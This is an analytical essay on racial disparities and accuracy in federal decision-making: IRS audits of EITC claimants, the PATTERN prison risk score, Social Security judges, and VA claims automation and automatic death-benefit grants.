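Suppose qualified people in Group B are twice as likely to be denied as those in Group A, and an examiner checks 30 denials from each group and recognizes every wrongful one. On average she will find about two in Group A's files and four in Group B's. That is too few to reveal a pattern, and more than a quarter of such examiners would find at least as many mistakes in Group A's files as in Group B's. Most would not keep a count by group. Real examiners also miss mistakes, because a wrongful denial usually cites something plausible, such as a gap in the medical record.

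Bias can also exist when each decision looks right on its own. Suppose two groups of taxpayers each include 100 people who owe more tax, and an agency audits 60 of them in one group and 20 in the other. Every audit finds unpaid tax, so a supervisor who read all 80 files would approve them all. To detect the unequal treatment, someone would also have to count the people in each group who owed tax but were not audited.

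### Race and tax audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The disparity arose even though the IRS doesn't collect data on taxpayers' race and doesn't use race or home address to choose whom to audit. The research team included IRS and Treasury staff and used about 148 million returns for tax year 2014.

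The researchers first estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighborhood. Mortgage records show how common a first name is among Black people and among others. Census data provide the same information for surnames and for areas of about 600 to 3,000 residents. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, combines them:

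odds of being Black = odds in the population × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighborhood ratio

Each ratio is how many times more common the name or neighborhood is among Black people than among others. About 12 percent of the population is Black, so the odds that a taxpayer is Black start at 0.12/0.88, or 0.136. If the taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people, the surname three times and the neighborhood four times, the odds become 0.136 × 2 × 3 × 4, or about 3.3, which is a probability of 77 percent.

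The formula assumes that names and neighborhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which probably isn't quite true. To check the estimates, Treasury staff matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that list self-reported race. The estimates were reasonably accurate, and using neighborhood alone gave similar results.

The researchers then calculated the audit gap in two ways. The first counts a taxpayer with a 77 percent probability as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. The second fits a straight line to audit rates at different probabilities and reads off the difference between 0 and 100 percent. Each has a known bias:

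first estimate = true gap − average Cov(audit, race | probability) / Var(race)

second estimate = true gap + average Cov(audit, probability | race) / Var(probability)

The first estimate is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other people with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is too high if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with higher probabilities more often. Both conditions held in North Carolina, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. By the first estimate, the IRS audited 1.24 percent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. By the second, the gap was 1.34 points.

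Most of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which pays low- and middle-income workers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants more than most other people, but Elzayn and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the gap to this. Around 70 percent comes from the IRS auditing Black claimants more often than other claimants, though this share depends on how one divides the gap. Differences in unpaid tax don't fully explain the higher audit rate, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others who had underreported by similar amounts.

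### The choice that produced the gap

The IRS has to choose a goal for its audits as well as predict who has underpaid. Its main program for auditing EITC claimants targets people who have claimed too much in *refundable credits*, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. It could instead target the people who have underpaid the most in total, whatever the cause.

The IRS also audits a random sample of returns, almost line by line, to learn how common errors are. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these research audits to simulate how returns would be selected for audit under different goals. In every row of the table, the IRS audits 1.45 percent of EITC claimants.

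| How the IRS picks EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the goal from finding credit overclaims to finding total underpayment reverses the gap. Credit overclaims often involve a child whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, an error found in about 27 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16 percent of other claimants' returns. One likely reason for the difference is that the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married. The largest total underpayments usually come from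 people who hide so much business income that they seem poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately non-Black.

The goal of finding the largest credit overclaims explains only part of the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants. If the IRS could identify those overclaims perfectly, the gap would be 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.96 in practice. Prediction errors probably account for some of the difference. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check who may claim a child, and the father's details are missing more often for children claimed on Black taxpayers' returns.

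Human review of the selected returns would probably not have exposed this bias. A program selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns with no examiner involved. Examiners reviewing its choices would have found most of them reasonable. In the simulation that targets predicted credit overclaims, 89 percent of the selected returns had underreported tax.

Credit audits are also cheap. Auditing an EITC return costs the IRS $23 on average, or about $370 if the return has substantial business income. In simulations, targeting total underpayment would raise the average cost of an audit by roughly $310 but find about $4,200 more in underreported tax. The IRS might not collect all the tax that auditors assess.

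Elzayn and colleagues therefore suggest putting more weight on total underpayment, which Congress doesn't forbid. They expect the IRS would at first have to audit fewer EITC returns, because examining a business takes more time and expertise. It might later save money by asking for proof of business deductions by mail, which the IRS said in 2023 it planned to study. The IRS's recent loss of revenue agents will have made switching to complex audits harder. The study found similar gaps in other tax years from 2010 to 2018, but its data end too early to show whether the gap has since narrowed.

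### How the prison risk score works

The government records race in federal prisons, and a law requires it to check a risk score for racial differences. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to create a risk assessment for prisoners, then review it, retest it and publish the results every year. The department's tool is called PATTERN.

PATTERN adds up points for facts such as age, criminal history and completed programs. Men and women are scored separately, each on a general scale for any recidivism and another for violent recidivism. Recidivism means a new arrest within three years of release or, on the general scale, a return to federal custody in that time. Prisoners eligible for time credits can earn up to 10 days toward early release for every 30 days of programming. Those who stay at minimum or low risk on both scales earn five more days.

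For example, a 28-year-old man gets 28 points for age on the general scale. A moderate criminal history might add 16, and a high school diploma subtracts 2. If he has an untreated drug problem and nothing else that affects the score, his total is 42, which is medium risk. Completing two programs subtracts 6 points and moves him to low risk, so he could start earning the extra days.

The Justice Department's 2025 AI inventory labels PATTERN high-impact, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. The inventory also describes PATTERN as agentic AI in use since July 2025, although the score is a sum of points and the Bureau of Prisons adopted it in January 2020. The annual reviews are a much better source on PATTERN.

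The National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, hires outside consultants to do the reviews. Rhys Hester of Clemson University and Ryan Labrecque of RTI International, a research organization, did the fourth one. The Department of Justice (2020) says an Independent Review Committee played a critical part in developing the tool.

According to the National Institute of Justice (2021), its consultants also worked with Bureau of Prisons researchers to correct problems in the PATTERN score. A federal research library describes *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023) as the tool's first external validation, but two of the paper's three authors also did the official reviews. Reviewers who have helped repair a tool may find it harder to criticize, though these consultants' reports contain unflattering results.

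### What the reviews found

The fourth review is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). It covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year ending September 2019. The consultants calculated the risk scores these people would have had and compared them with what happened over the next three years.

PATTERN predicts recidivism fairly well overall. About 78 percent of the time, a randomly chosen man who had a new arrest or returned to custody has a higher general score than a randomly chosen man who did neither. But the same score corresponds to different recidivism rates in different groups. The table shows results for men on the general scale, where "higher risk" combines the medium and high categories.

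| Men, general scale | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism within three years | 43.2% | 50.0% | 42.3% | 72.4% | 27.7% |
| Rated higher risk | 38.0% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.3% | 26.0% |
| Rated higher risk, among men with no recidivism | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% | 12% |
| Rated lower risk, among men with recidivism | 37% | 23% | 39% | 25% | 37% |
| Recidivism compared with white men with the same score, in points | – | −6.6 | −4.3 | +12.5 | −9.3 |

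PATTERN *overpredicts* a group's risk if its members have less recidivism than white people with the same score, and *underpredicts* it if they have more. On the general scale, it overpredicts for Black, Hispanic and Asian men and underpredicts for Native American men. The results for women are similar. Black women had 7.9 points less recidivism than white women with the same score, and Native American women had 11.1 points more.

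On the violence scale, by contrast, Black men had 4.9 points more violent recidivism than white men with the same score. Correcting both scales would lower Black men's general scores and raise their violence scores. Because the extra credits require low risk on both scales, the two corrections could partly cancel out.

Among men with no recidivism, 41 percent of Black men and 19 percent of white men received a higher-risk rating, which would rule out the extra credits and keep them in prison longer. A case manager could add up every prisoner's points correctly without seeing this difference.

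In January 2021, a year after prisons began using PATTERN, the first review also reported mistakes in how officials had built and used the score, with discrepancies in its scoring, coding and definitions. The Bureau of Prisons fixed the typographical errors on its forms but waited for approval before recalculating the point values. It adopted the rebuilt tool, version 1.3, in April 2022, so prisons used a version with known faults for about 15 months after the review.

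One mismatch between PATTERN's design and its use remained in the fourth review. Its developers treated prisoners on a waiting list for high school equivalency classes as not taking part, but the Bureau of Prisons counts them as enrolled. Counting them as enrolled lowers a man's score on the general scale by one point and a woman's by three. The effect is small, but it shows why someone has to compare a tool's design with how staff use it.

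### What the reviews changed

Version 1.3 fixed the coding problems but neither reduced nor worsened the racial differences in prediction. In April 2022 the attorney general also changed the general scale's cutoffs between risk categories, which reduced the tool's racial impact, according to the National Institute of Justice. Moving a cutoff changes who qualifies for the extra credits, but a given score still corresponds to different recidivism rates in different groups.

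The gap for Hispanic men then narrowed from about 6 points to 4.3 between the third and fourth reviews. It grew from 6.9 to 7.9 for Black women and also worsened for Black men. The institute called the disparity its leading concern and added Greg Ridgeway, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, to the team.

One possible remedy is to predict new convictions instead of new arrests. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behavior, a score that predicts arrests will overstate their risk of reoffending. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a measure of reconviction. A year later, the institute did not know when the data would be ready.

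PATTERN shows the value and the weakness of monitoring required by statute. The public can see error rates by race, and the reviewers caught coding mistakes that might otherwise have lasted for years. But the First Step Act only requires the department to reduce disparities "to the greatest extent possible", and the gap for Black prisoners was still growing in the fourth review.

These reviews also covered only people released before PATTERN was in use, so they did not check the scores that staff assigned. The institute expected its next review to be the first to include some of those scores. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a First Step Act office that will monitor compliance and evaluate programs. The announcement does not mention PATTERN.

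### Why a score cannot pass every fairness test

People disagree about what a fair score would be. One could ask that a higher-risk rating be equally accurate in each group, or that people who stay out of trouble face the same chance of a false alarm. If groups have different recidivism rates, an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both and also miss the same share of recidivism in each group. The measures are linked:

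false alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − a) / a] × (1 − m)

Here p is the group's recidivism rate, a is the share of higher-risk ratings that turn out to be correct, and m is the share of recidivists whom the tool rates lower risk. Suppose a is 70 percent and m is 30 percent for both Black and white men. Their actual recidivism rates were 50.0 and 43.2 percent, so the false alarm rates would still differ, at 30 percent for Black men and 23 percent for white men.

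This arithmetic makes some gap in false alarms unavoidable if the other two measures are equal, but the gap doesn't have to be as large as the 22 points the reviewers found. More Black men score above the cutoff, which raises their false alarm rate and lowers their miss rate. The government could equalize the false alarm rates by setting a different cutoff for each race, but it would then be treating prisoners differently because of their race.

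The institute gives priority to whether the same score corresponds to the same risk in every group. That is a reasonable test of a prediction, but a prisoner who would have stayed out of trouble may care more about the false alarm rate, so an agency should publish both measures.

### Data, privacy and policy

Many agencies can't do a review like PATTERN's because they don't record race or can't use the records they have. The immigration detention data that Hausman studied, for instance, did not include race or nationality.

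Estimates from names can fill part of the gap. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes another method and applies it to the tax deduction for mortgage interest, so researchers can study who benefits from a tax rule as well as whom the IRS audits. But such estimates describe groups and can't establish whether a particular taxpayer is Black, so an agency couldn't use them to find and reopen individual cases. They also depend on assumptions that need checking. For people who don't claim the EITC, Elzayn and colleagues could not confirm that their upper estimate was a true upper limit.

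Good records don't help much when a group is very small. The PATTERN review included only 96 Asian women, one of whom had a new violent arrest. Agencies usually solve this by oversampling small groups, but the reviewers already had nearly everyone released that year, so they would have to combine data from several years.

Privacy law slows this work. The Treasury had to check the audit study for confidential taxpayer information before the researchers could release it. Its economists handled the steps that used names, in a secure setting, and gave the other researchers anonymized results. Other researchers have linked tax data to the race people report to the Census Bureau, but legal and institutional limits kept Elzayn and colleagues from doing the same.

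Federal policy has also moved away from this kind of comparison. In civil rights law, *disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of their race or another protected trait. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral rule harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. The IRS gap looks like a question of disparate impact, since the selection software did not use race.

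A 2021 executive order on racial equity had pushed agencies to look for such gaps, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In April 2025 he signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order concerns legal liability and doesn't forbid agencies to compare their own error rates, but it removes one reason to do so. M-25-21 still requires monitoring for impacts that may break civil rights law, but an agency could now decide that an unintended gap isn't such an impact.

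The First Step Act is more durable because a president can't repeal a statute by executive order. Agencies also have a reason, independent of civil rights policy, to run outcome audits. The IRS study began by examining race and found a way to detect more unpaid tax.

### Whether agencies should record race

The main argument for collecting data on race is that a system can produce racial differences even when race isn't one of its inputs. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told FedScoop that AI is very good at learning related variables and "figuring out how to be biased" even when instructed not to. Tax audits show that the choice of a system's goal can create a racial gap by itself. With self-reported race, an agency could measure the gap directly and find the people it had harmed.

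There are also serious arguments against recording people's race. Staff who can see a person's race can act on it, and records made for research could leak or be used for enforcement. People who distrust the government may refuse to answer or avoid applying for benefits. Leaving race out of records also offers some protection. Because the IRS's automated process had no information on race, Elzayn and colleagues could be confident that the agency wasn't deliberately selecting Black EITC claimants for audit.

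These objections are strongest when race appears in the case file. An agency could instead keep data on race in a separate statistical office, where neither caseworkers nor the software could access them. The office would match the data to finished decisions and return only group totals. The Treasury used a similar arrangement for the audit study, but the public would have to trust that the office would stay separate under later administrations.

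As a smaller step, an agency could ask a random sample of people for their race and use the answers to check estimates based on names. The audit study used North Carolina voter records for this kind of check. Sampling would require data on thousands of people instead of millions, but those who declined to answer might differ from those who agreed.

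## Speed and accuracy in federal benefit programs

An agency can judge its software only by comparing it with the staff who would otherwise do the work. Staff decisions vary widely, and agencies' own measures of staff accuracy are often less reliable than they appear.

### How far human adjudicators differ

In fiscal 2023, 1,062 of Social Security's administrative law judges each disposed of more than 200 appeals. On average they allowed 57 percent of the claims they decided, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025). Individual judges' rates ranged from 6 to 95 percent.

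In one hearing office, one judge allowed 91 percent of claims and another allowed 21 percent. Social Security assigns cases by rotation, with some exceptions, so the two should have received broadly similar claims. If they did, they would have disagreed on at least 70 percent of claims had both decided the same ones. Assuming each claim has one right answer, their error rates would add up to at least 70 percent, an average of at least 35 percent each.

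That estimate is too high if their cases differed. GAO tried to control for such differences using certain characteristics of claimants, judges and hearing offices. It still estimated that the allowance rate for a typical claim could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge (reported in Biggs 2018). Social Security officials told GAO that this wasn't surprising, because appeals are complex and judges have discretion.

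The inspector general's staff asked 27 hearing office employees for explanations. Twelve said that judges interpret the same evidence differently. Nine pointed to health care, since claimants in areas with better care tend to have fuller medical files, which the employees believed made a favorable decision more likely. Seven mentioned regional differences, such as heavy industry causing injuries that are easier to prove.

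Judges can become more consistent without software. FEDweek reports that GAO found variation among judges narrowed between 2007 and 2015, a period of stronger quality assurance and more training. But the range in 2023 was almost as wide as in 2010, when it ran from 9 to 100 percent.

Social Security's main quality measure for judges is the "agree rate", which is how often its Appeals Council finds that a judge's decision rests on substantial evidence and contains no legal error or abuse of discretion that would justify sending it back or reversing it. Most of the 24 judges with the highest and lowest allowance rates had an agree rate above 70 percent. The SSA Office of the Inspector General concludes that an unusual allowance rate doesn't by itself indicate wrong decisions.

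That is fair to the individual judges, but it makes the agree rate a poor measure of accuracy. Judges at both extremes can pass the test because the evidence in a close case may reasonably support either answer. For some of the 24 judges, the rate was also based on very few decisions, in some cases only two. A rate just above 70 percent would still mean that the Council found fault with more than a quarter of the decisions it reviewed.

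Pressure for speed affects human decisions too. Social Security has typically expected each judge to decide 500 to 700 cases a year, and 87 percent of judges in a GAO survey called that too many, according to NOSSCR, an association of people who represent claimants. Judges said that rushing made them more likely to rule for the claimant. GAO also found that the agency curtailed two of its five quality reviews of judges' decisions in 2016 because it had moved staff to help decide claims faster.

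### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best evidence on whether a second human check improves federal benefit decisions comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears veterans' appeals of VA decisions. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft opinions for review by a team of full-time staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The program was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions reversed on appeal.

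*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016 to test whether reviewing draft decisions at the Board of Veterans' Appeals reduced appeals and reversals. The Board chose drafts for review at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been equally difficult on average, and any later difference in outcomes would be due to the review. The study found no appreciable difference in appeals or reversals.

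The attorneys apparently achieved very little by reading the drafts and writing the memoranda. The estimates were precise, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. The small share of drafts that the attorneys read doesn't explain it either, because the comparison covers what happened to the reviewed cases themselves. But the method could miss one benefit, because if judges wrote more carefully knowing that the attorneys might pick any draft, reviewed and unreviewed decisions would have improved together.

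Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the program's design probably made it ineffective, because meeting the Board's target for "accuracy" conflicted with correcting errors. Each error a reviewer recorded lowered the Board's reported accuracy, so a lenient reviewer helped it meet the target. The Board reported 94 percent accuracy for 2018, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. That year, its output rose 62 percent, from 52,661 decisions to 85,288.

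David Ames, a member of the research team, had been chief of the VA's Office of Quality Review, according to SIEPR. In a later review, GAO found that the Board still checked a random sample of drafts each month for certain types of error that it had defined. GAO also found shortfalls in how the Board calculated its accuracy rate.

Automation bias can't explain this failure, since the reviewers were checking the work of human judges. The reviewers were trained lawyers whose full-time job was to find mistakes. An agency that adds a human check to its software could have the same failure if it rewards reviewers for reporting few errors. To avoid this, it could have one office correct cases and a separate office measure how many errors remain.

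### Software that gathers evidence for VA claims

VA disability compensation pays veterans for conditions caused or worsened by military service. In the traditional process, one employee gathers the evidence and another, called a rater, decides the claim. The rater gives each condition a rating from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and these ratings determine the monthly payment.

A program called Automated Decision Support now does much of the evidence gathering by searching the veteran's file and federal records and compiling a summary sheet. The rater still has to review the evidence and choose the rating. The program is part of a $485 million contract with IBM and covers more than 170 of the VA's diagnostic codes, according to The War Horse, a news organization that covers the military. The VA also planned a tool that would propose a rating for staff to approve, but has paused it indefinitely.

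Paul Shute, who used to direct benefits automation at the VA, says making the decision is one of the quickest parts of the process. If so, software can save a lot of time without taking over the decision. The risk is that raters will rely on an incomplete summary.

The first trial of the VA's claims automation software began in Boise, Idaho, in December 2021. The software extracted blood pressure readings and medications for veterans who wanted a higher rating for hypertension. The VA chose hypertension because the rating depends on objective measurements. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined 60 of the 183 claims completed by September 2022.

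The inspectors found duplicate, incorrect or missing evidence on 28 of the 60 summary sheets. One sheet listed a blood pressure reading from 1902 for a veteran born in 1959 and presented several oxygen levels as blood pressure. The software also couldn't search some of the records that raters had to consider. VA staff said they had improved the search software, and they encouraged the inspectors to examine later claims. The inspectors found faults in 17 of the 30 later sheets, compared with 11 of the 30 earlier ones.

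Raters decided 16 of the 60 claims wrongly (27 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points). In one case, a summary sheet showed two blood pressure readings from the same day, one of them high enough for a larger payment. A third reading, in the veteran's treatment records, was too low, but the rater apparently didn't look for it and granted the increase. Nothing on the sheet showed that a reading was missing, which made the error harder to notice than a reading dated 1902.

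But the inspectors blamed most of the wrong decisions on unclear instructions from the automation office. An official there had told staff that one blood pressure reading could be enough, while the VA's manual required three readings in an examination for this kind of claim. When the VA's national quality reviewers checked 35 automated cases decided on a single reading, 27 needed correction. Raters told the inspectors that they would decide the same claim differently depending on whether it was automated. The project had therefore introduced a new inconsistency among human decisions, although automation was supposed to reduce such inconsistency.

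The VA's own reviewers missed these problems. Internal reviewers examined summary sheets from 167 of the 183 claims and reported 100 percent accuracy, even for sheets that the inspectors found deficient. A contractor then reviewed 37 sheets and found errors on every one. Only three of the 183 claims had received an ordinary quality review of the decision itself, and those reviews found no errors.

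The VA replied that the software was at a very early stage and that its limits in reading typed and handwritten documents were normal. It also argued that a decision's accuracy is not directly linked to the technology that supports it. The first point is reasonable, and the inspector general accepted the VA's progress in December 2025, according to The War Horse. The second seems inconsistent with the case of the rater who apparently relied on two readings when there were three. Still, the inspectors didn't measure the error rate for hypertension claims decided without the software, so their results don't show that automation made decisions worse.

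### Whether the VA saved time

The automation office reported that a hypertension claim took 61.3 days with the traditional process and 25.1 days with the software. The office produced those figures itself, and a VA quality official acknowledged that claims in the trial might have moved faster because staff gave them priority. Any such advantage would disappear if the VA automated most claims, since staff couldn't prioritize them all.

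The time to complete a claim includes the rater's review, because the claim isn't finished until the rater decides. It doesn't include time spent correcting wrong decisions. Suppose staff had redone the 27 percent of claims that were wrong, and each claim had taken another 61.3 days. The average would have risen from 25.1 days to about 41, and the saving would have fallen from 36 days to about 20. A fair comparison would make the same adjustment for claims decided without the software, but nobody had measured their error rate.

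The number of days a claim takes is also different from the hours of work it requires. The automation office reported a 20 percent reduction in manual steps, and the inspectors accepted that skipping the first evidence-gathering employee would generally reduce those steps. But they concluded that the summary sheet did not reduce raters' workload, because raters still had to search the records themselves.

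The figures for the whole disability program are more impressive but harder to interpret. According to MeriTalk, the average time to process a claim fell from 141.5 days in January 2025 to 80.7 days in early 2026, and officials credited automation. The VA also completed a record 3 million claims in fiscal 2025.

More staff and overtime could also have helped the VA process claims faster. It added more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and they were gaining experience. In 2025 it raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month, or about a seventh of a normal schedule. Nobody can tell how much of the 61-day improvement came from automation without comparing similar claims processed with and without the software during the same period.

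VA's accuracy rate depends on whether it counts individual medical issues or whole claims. In the spring of 2026, VA reviewers judged that raters had decided about 94 percent of individual issues correctly, compared with a target of 98 percent, and 84 percent of whole claims. The rate for whole claims is lower because a claim can include several issues. If a claim has three, and raters get each right 94 percent of the time independently, they will get the whole claim right 83 percent of the time. At an accuracy rate of 84 percent, 3 million claims a year would include about 480,000 with at least one mistake.

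The accuracy rate for individual issues was close to 97 percent in early 2022, before the VA hired thousands of inexperienced staff, and later fell to 90 percent. The recovery to 94 percent might be due to better software, more experienced raters or both. Jason Anderson, a former rater, told The War Horse that the software helped him process more claims but was "really hit or miss". He often had to find what it had missed or fix an error. The days per claim include that work but don't measure the hours spent on it.

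These accuracy figures come from specialists who check three to five randomly chosen claims from each rater every month. Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, compares this to police officers investigating themselves and would rather count successful appeals. The Board's experience partly supports his suspicion, but counting successful appeals would miss wrongful awards and claimants who give up. A VA official told Congress that the appeal rate has stayed at around 11 percent, though the number of appeals has grown. The 80.7-day average excludes the time spent on those appeals.

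VA software can also make mistakes after the rater has chosen the ratings. VA Office of Inspector General (2025) investigated an allegation that a calculator produced wrong payment amounts for several combinations of disabilities. According to Dayton Daily News' *VA's disability calculator produced wrong results, costing some vets thousands of dollars*, errors in the calculator lowered payments for certain complex illnesses and injuries. The inspectors didn't base this finding on identified veterans' claims, so it doesn't show how many people lost money.

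Overriding an automated decision does not always improve it. FedScoop's *VA OIG* describes a dozen improper overrides of the VA's claims software that led to more than $67,000 in wrongful payments and medical costs. The inspector general attributed the problem to a lack of justification for the overrides and limited oversight of the software.

### Faster claims and cleaner drafts at Social Security

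Social Security's Quick Disability Determination model moves claims that are likely to be approved to the front of the queue. The shorter wait helps these claimants, especially those who are seriously ill, but it doesn't show that examiners are doing less work.

Suppose an examiner has two claims, one that takes an hour and one that takes four. If she starts with the long claim, the claimants wait four and five hours, an average of 4.5. If she starts with the short one, they wait one and five hours, an average of three. The average wait falls by a third, though she works five hours either way. An agency that reports only the average wait could therefore mistake a better ordering of claims for a reduction in labor.

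Sorting claims by how likely they are to be approved can also affect accuracy. An examiner who knows why a claim is at the front of the queue may expect to approve it and read the file less carefully. Social Security could check for this by re-deciding a sample of high-scoring claims, and should include the staff hours in the cost of the tool.

Insight, the program that checks draft decisions, comes closer to what the Board's attorneys did. It can check every draft, and it has no accuracy target to meet. But it can detect only problems that its designers anticipated, and someone still has to decide whether each alert is right. Verifying an alert that a regulation doesn't match the claimant's age takes a minute, but deciding whether a judge has given too little weight to a doctor's opinion requires reading the evidence.

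The Board's random selection would be a good way to test Insight. Social Security could turn off the alerts for a random share of drafts, then compare how often the Appeals Council or a court sends back decisions written with and without them. It could also record how long writers spend on the alerts. The net saving would be the time saved by having fewer cases returned, minus the time spent checking alerts, including false ones.

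### Automatic approval of VA death benefits

An agency could let software approve clear cases and leave every refusal to people. The VA already does this for some claims for Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, a monthly payment to eligible relatives of certain veterans, including those whose deaths were connected to their service.

The VA began automating these claims in May 2020. The software reads the application, the death certificate and other documents, then applies fixed rules. If the claim satisfies every rule, the software can grant it, authorize payment and generate the letter without human involvement. The software never refuses a claim, and sends any that fail a rule at any stage to staff in Philadelphia, who process them as usual.

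U.S. Medicine also reports that the VA assured Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim. That may be accurate, because death benefits are a separate program, but a listener could easily have concluded that the VA never lets software make the final decision.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 automated grants from the year ending August 2024. It estimated that the software made about 8,100 grants that year and that the evidence supported most of them. At least 190 grants, or just over 2 percent, involved payment errors, totaling at least $2.7 million.

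Some of the errors favored survivors. The software granted benefits for deaths from conditions unrelated to military service and failed to verify that some claimants were eligible. Other errors left survivors underpaid, such as when the software left out the extra payment for those who need a caregiver. A survivor whose claim is approved has little reason to suspect that the payment is too low.

The inspectors also estimated that at least 8,000 decisions or letters broke legal requirements for documenting the evidence. At least 7,000 notices left out findings in the survivor's favor, for example that the veteran's death was connected to service. Those findings generally bind the VA in later reviews of the claim, so a survivor who doesn't know about them is in a weaker position if the VA reconsiders.

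Automated decisions look worse than human ones in some respects because they received more scrutiny. VA staff told the inspectors that human processors also often used a shorter explanation than the manual required. In March 2025, after hearing the inspectors' findings, the VA dropped the requirement for the longer explanation. The review gives no error rate for death claims that staff decided, so it is unclear whether people would have made fewer payment errors.

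The VA could have fixed one of the defects before automation began. In April 2020, an analyst reported that the software's decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. Officials decided that the decision and the letter together met the legal requirement, and closed the report that month. The defect remained four years later. The inspectors found similar problems in 20 more decisions from September and October 2025.

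Quality reviewers missed these problems partly because they used a narrower checklist for automated claims. It covered whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its rules and made the right decision, but not whether the letter met every legal requirement. The VA agreed to revise the checklist but disagreed that it should be identical to the one for manual claims. That objection has some merit, because when software builds thousands of letters from the same template, reviewers can check the template once and spend more time on errors that vary from case to case, such as a misread death certificate.

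In the PACT Act of 2022, Congress set out principles for the VA's plan to modernize its technology, including that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that claims processors should continue to make the decisions to approve claims. The VA Office of Inspector General found that neither the plan nor its supplement disclosed that software was granting some death benefits by itself. The VA has consulted its lawyers and says it is considering what to do next.

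M-25-21's monitoring requirement may also not apply to this program, because the program uses fixed rules to decide whether to grant the benefit, though the part that extracts data from scanned documents might count as AI. A federal program that makes thousands of decisions a year without a person could therefore have weaker monitoring requirements than one that only recommends decisions to staff.

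The published figures also don't measure the time this program saves. The VA said in May 2025 that improvements to its automation had led staff to process more than 1,000 payments or adjustments a day. That figure measures output and doesn't account for the hours needed to correct wrong payments, reissue defective letters or handle appeals.

### The cost of approving by machine

One argument for automatic approval is that it is fairer to claimants. People who clearly qualify get paid sooner, and software that can only approve claims can't wrongly refuse anyone. Staff also have more time for difficult claims. Under the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a human check is also worth more to the claimant before a refusal than before an approval.

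The main objection is the cost of wrong payments, which appeals rarely bring to light. Whether a human check is worth its cost depends on the amount at stake. Ignoring delay and reviewers' own mistakes, a check saves money if

e × d × L > c,

where e is the chance that an approval is wrong, d is the share of wrong approvals that reviewers stop, L is the average loss from each one, and c is the cost of a review.

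For the VA's death claims, dividing $2.7 million by 190 errors gives a rough value for L of $14,200 per error. If a half-hour check costs $30 and stops half of the wrong payments, it saves money when more than about 0.4 percent of approvals are wrong. The inspectors' minimum estimate was over 2 percent, so on these assumptions checking every grant would have cost about $243,000 and prevented about $1.35 million in payment errors. Some of those errors may have been underpayments, and correcting those would help survivors rather than save the government money.

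The error rate above which a check saves money falls as the benefit grows. Checking a single payment of $500 saves money only if more than 12 percent of approvals are wrong. The same check on a Social Security disability award worth $270,000 over a lifetime saves money if more than about one approval in 4,500 is wrong, assuming nobody would otherwise discover the mistake. Automatic approval therefore suits small or temporary benefits much better than lifelong ones.

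Reviewers may stop payments to people who qualify. With only 2 percent of approvals wrong, even fairly good reviewers could add more errors than they fix, so their review could save the government money and still increase the number of wrong decisions. The agency can limit this by having a second person confirm every refusal.

When a system follows fixed rules, correcting the rules usually takes less staff time than reviewing every case. Checking 8,100 grants for half an hour each takes 4,050 hours a year. Deciding a sample of 160 claims again would take 1,280 hours even if each needed a full working day, and staff could use the findings to correct the fault in every future claim.

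This will become harder if the VA replaces fixed rules with generative AI. The VA expects such systems to help with document intake, classification and "preliminary adjudication", according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony from GAO's chief scientist. He warned that users, and even the VA, may be unable to detect errors because they can't see how these systems produce their answers. If the VA can't trace a mistake to a written rule, it will have to rely more on repeated samples to find out whether a repair has worked.

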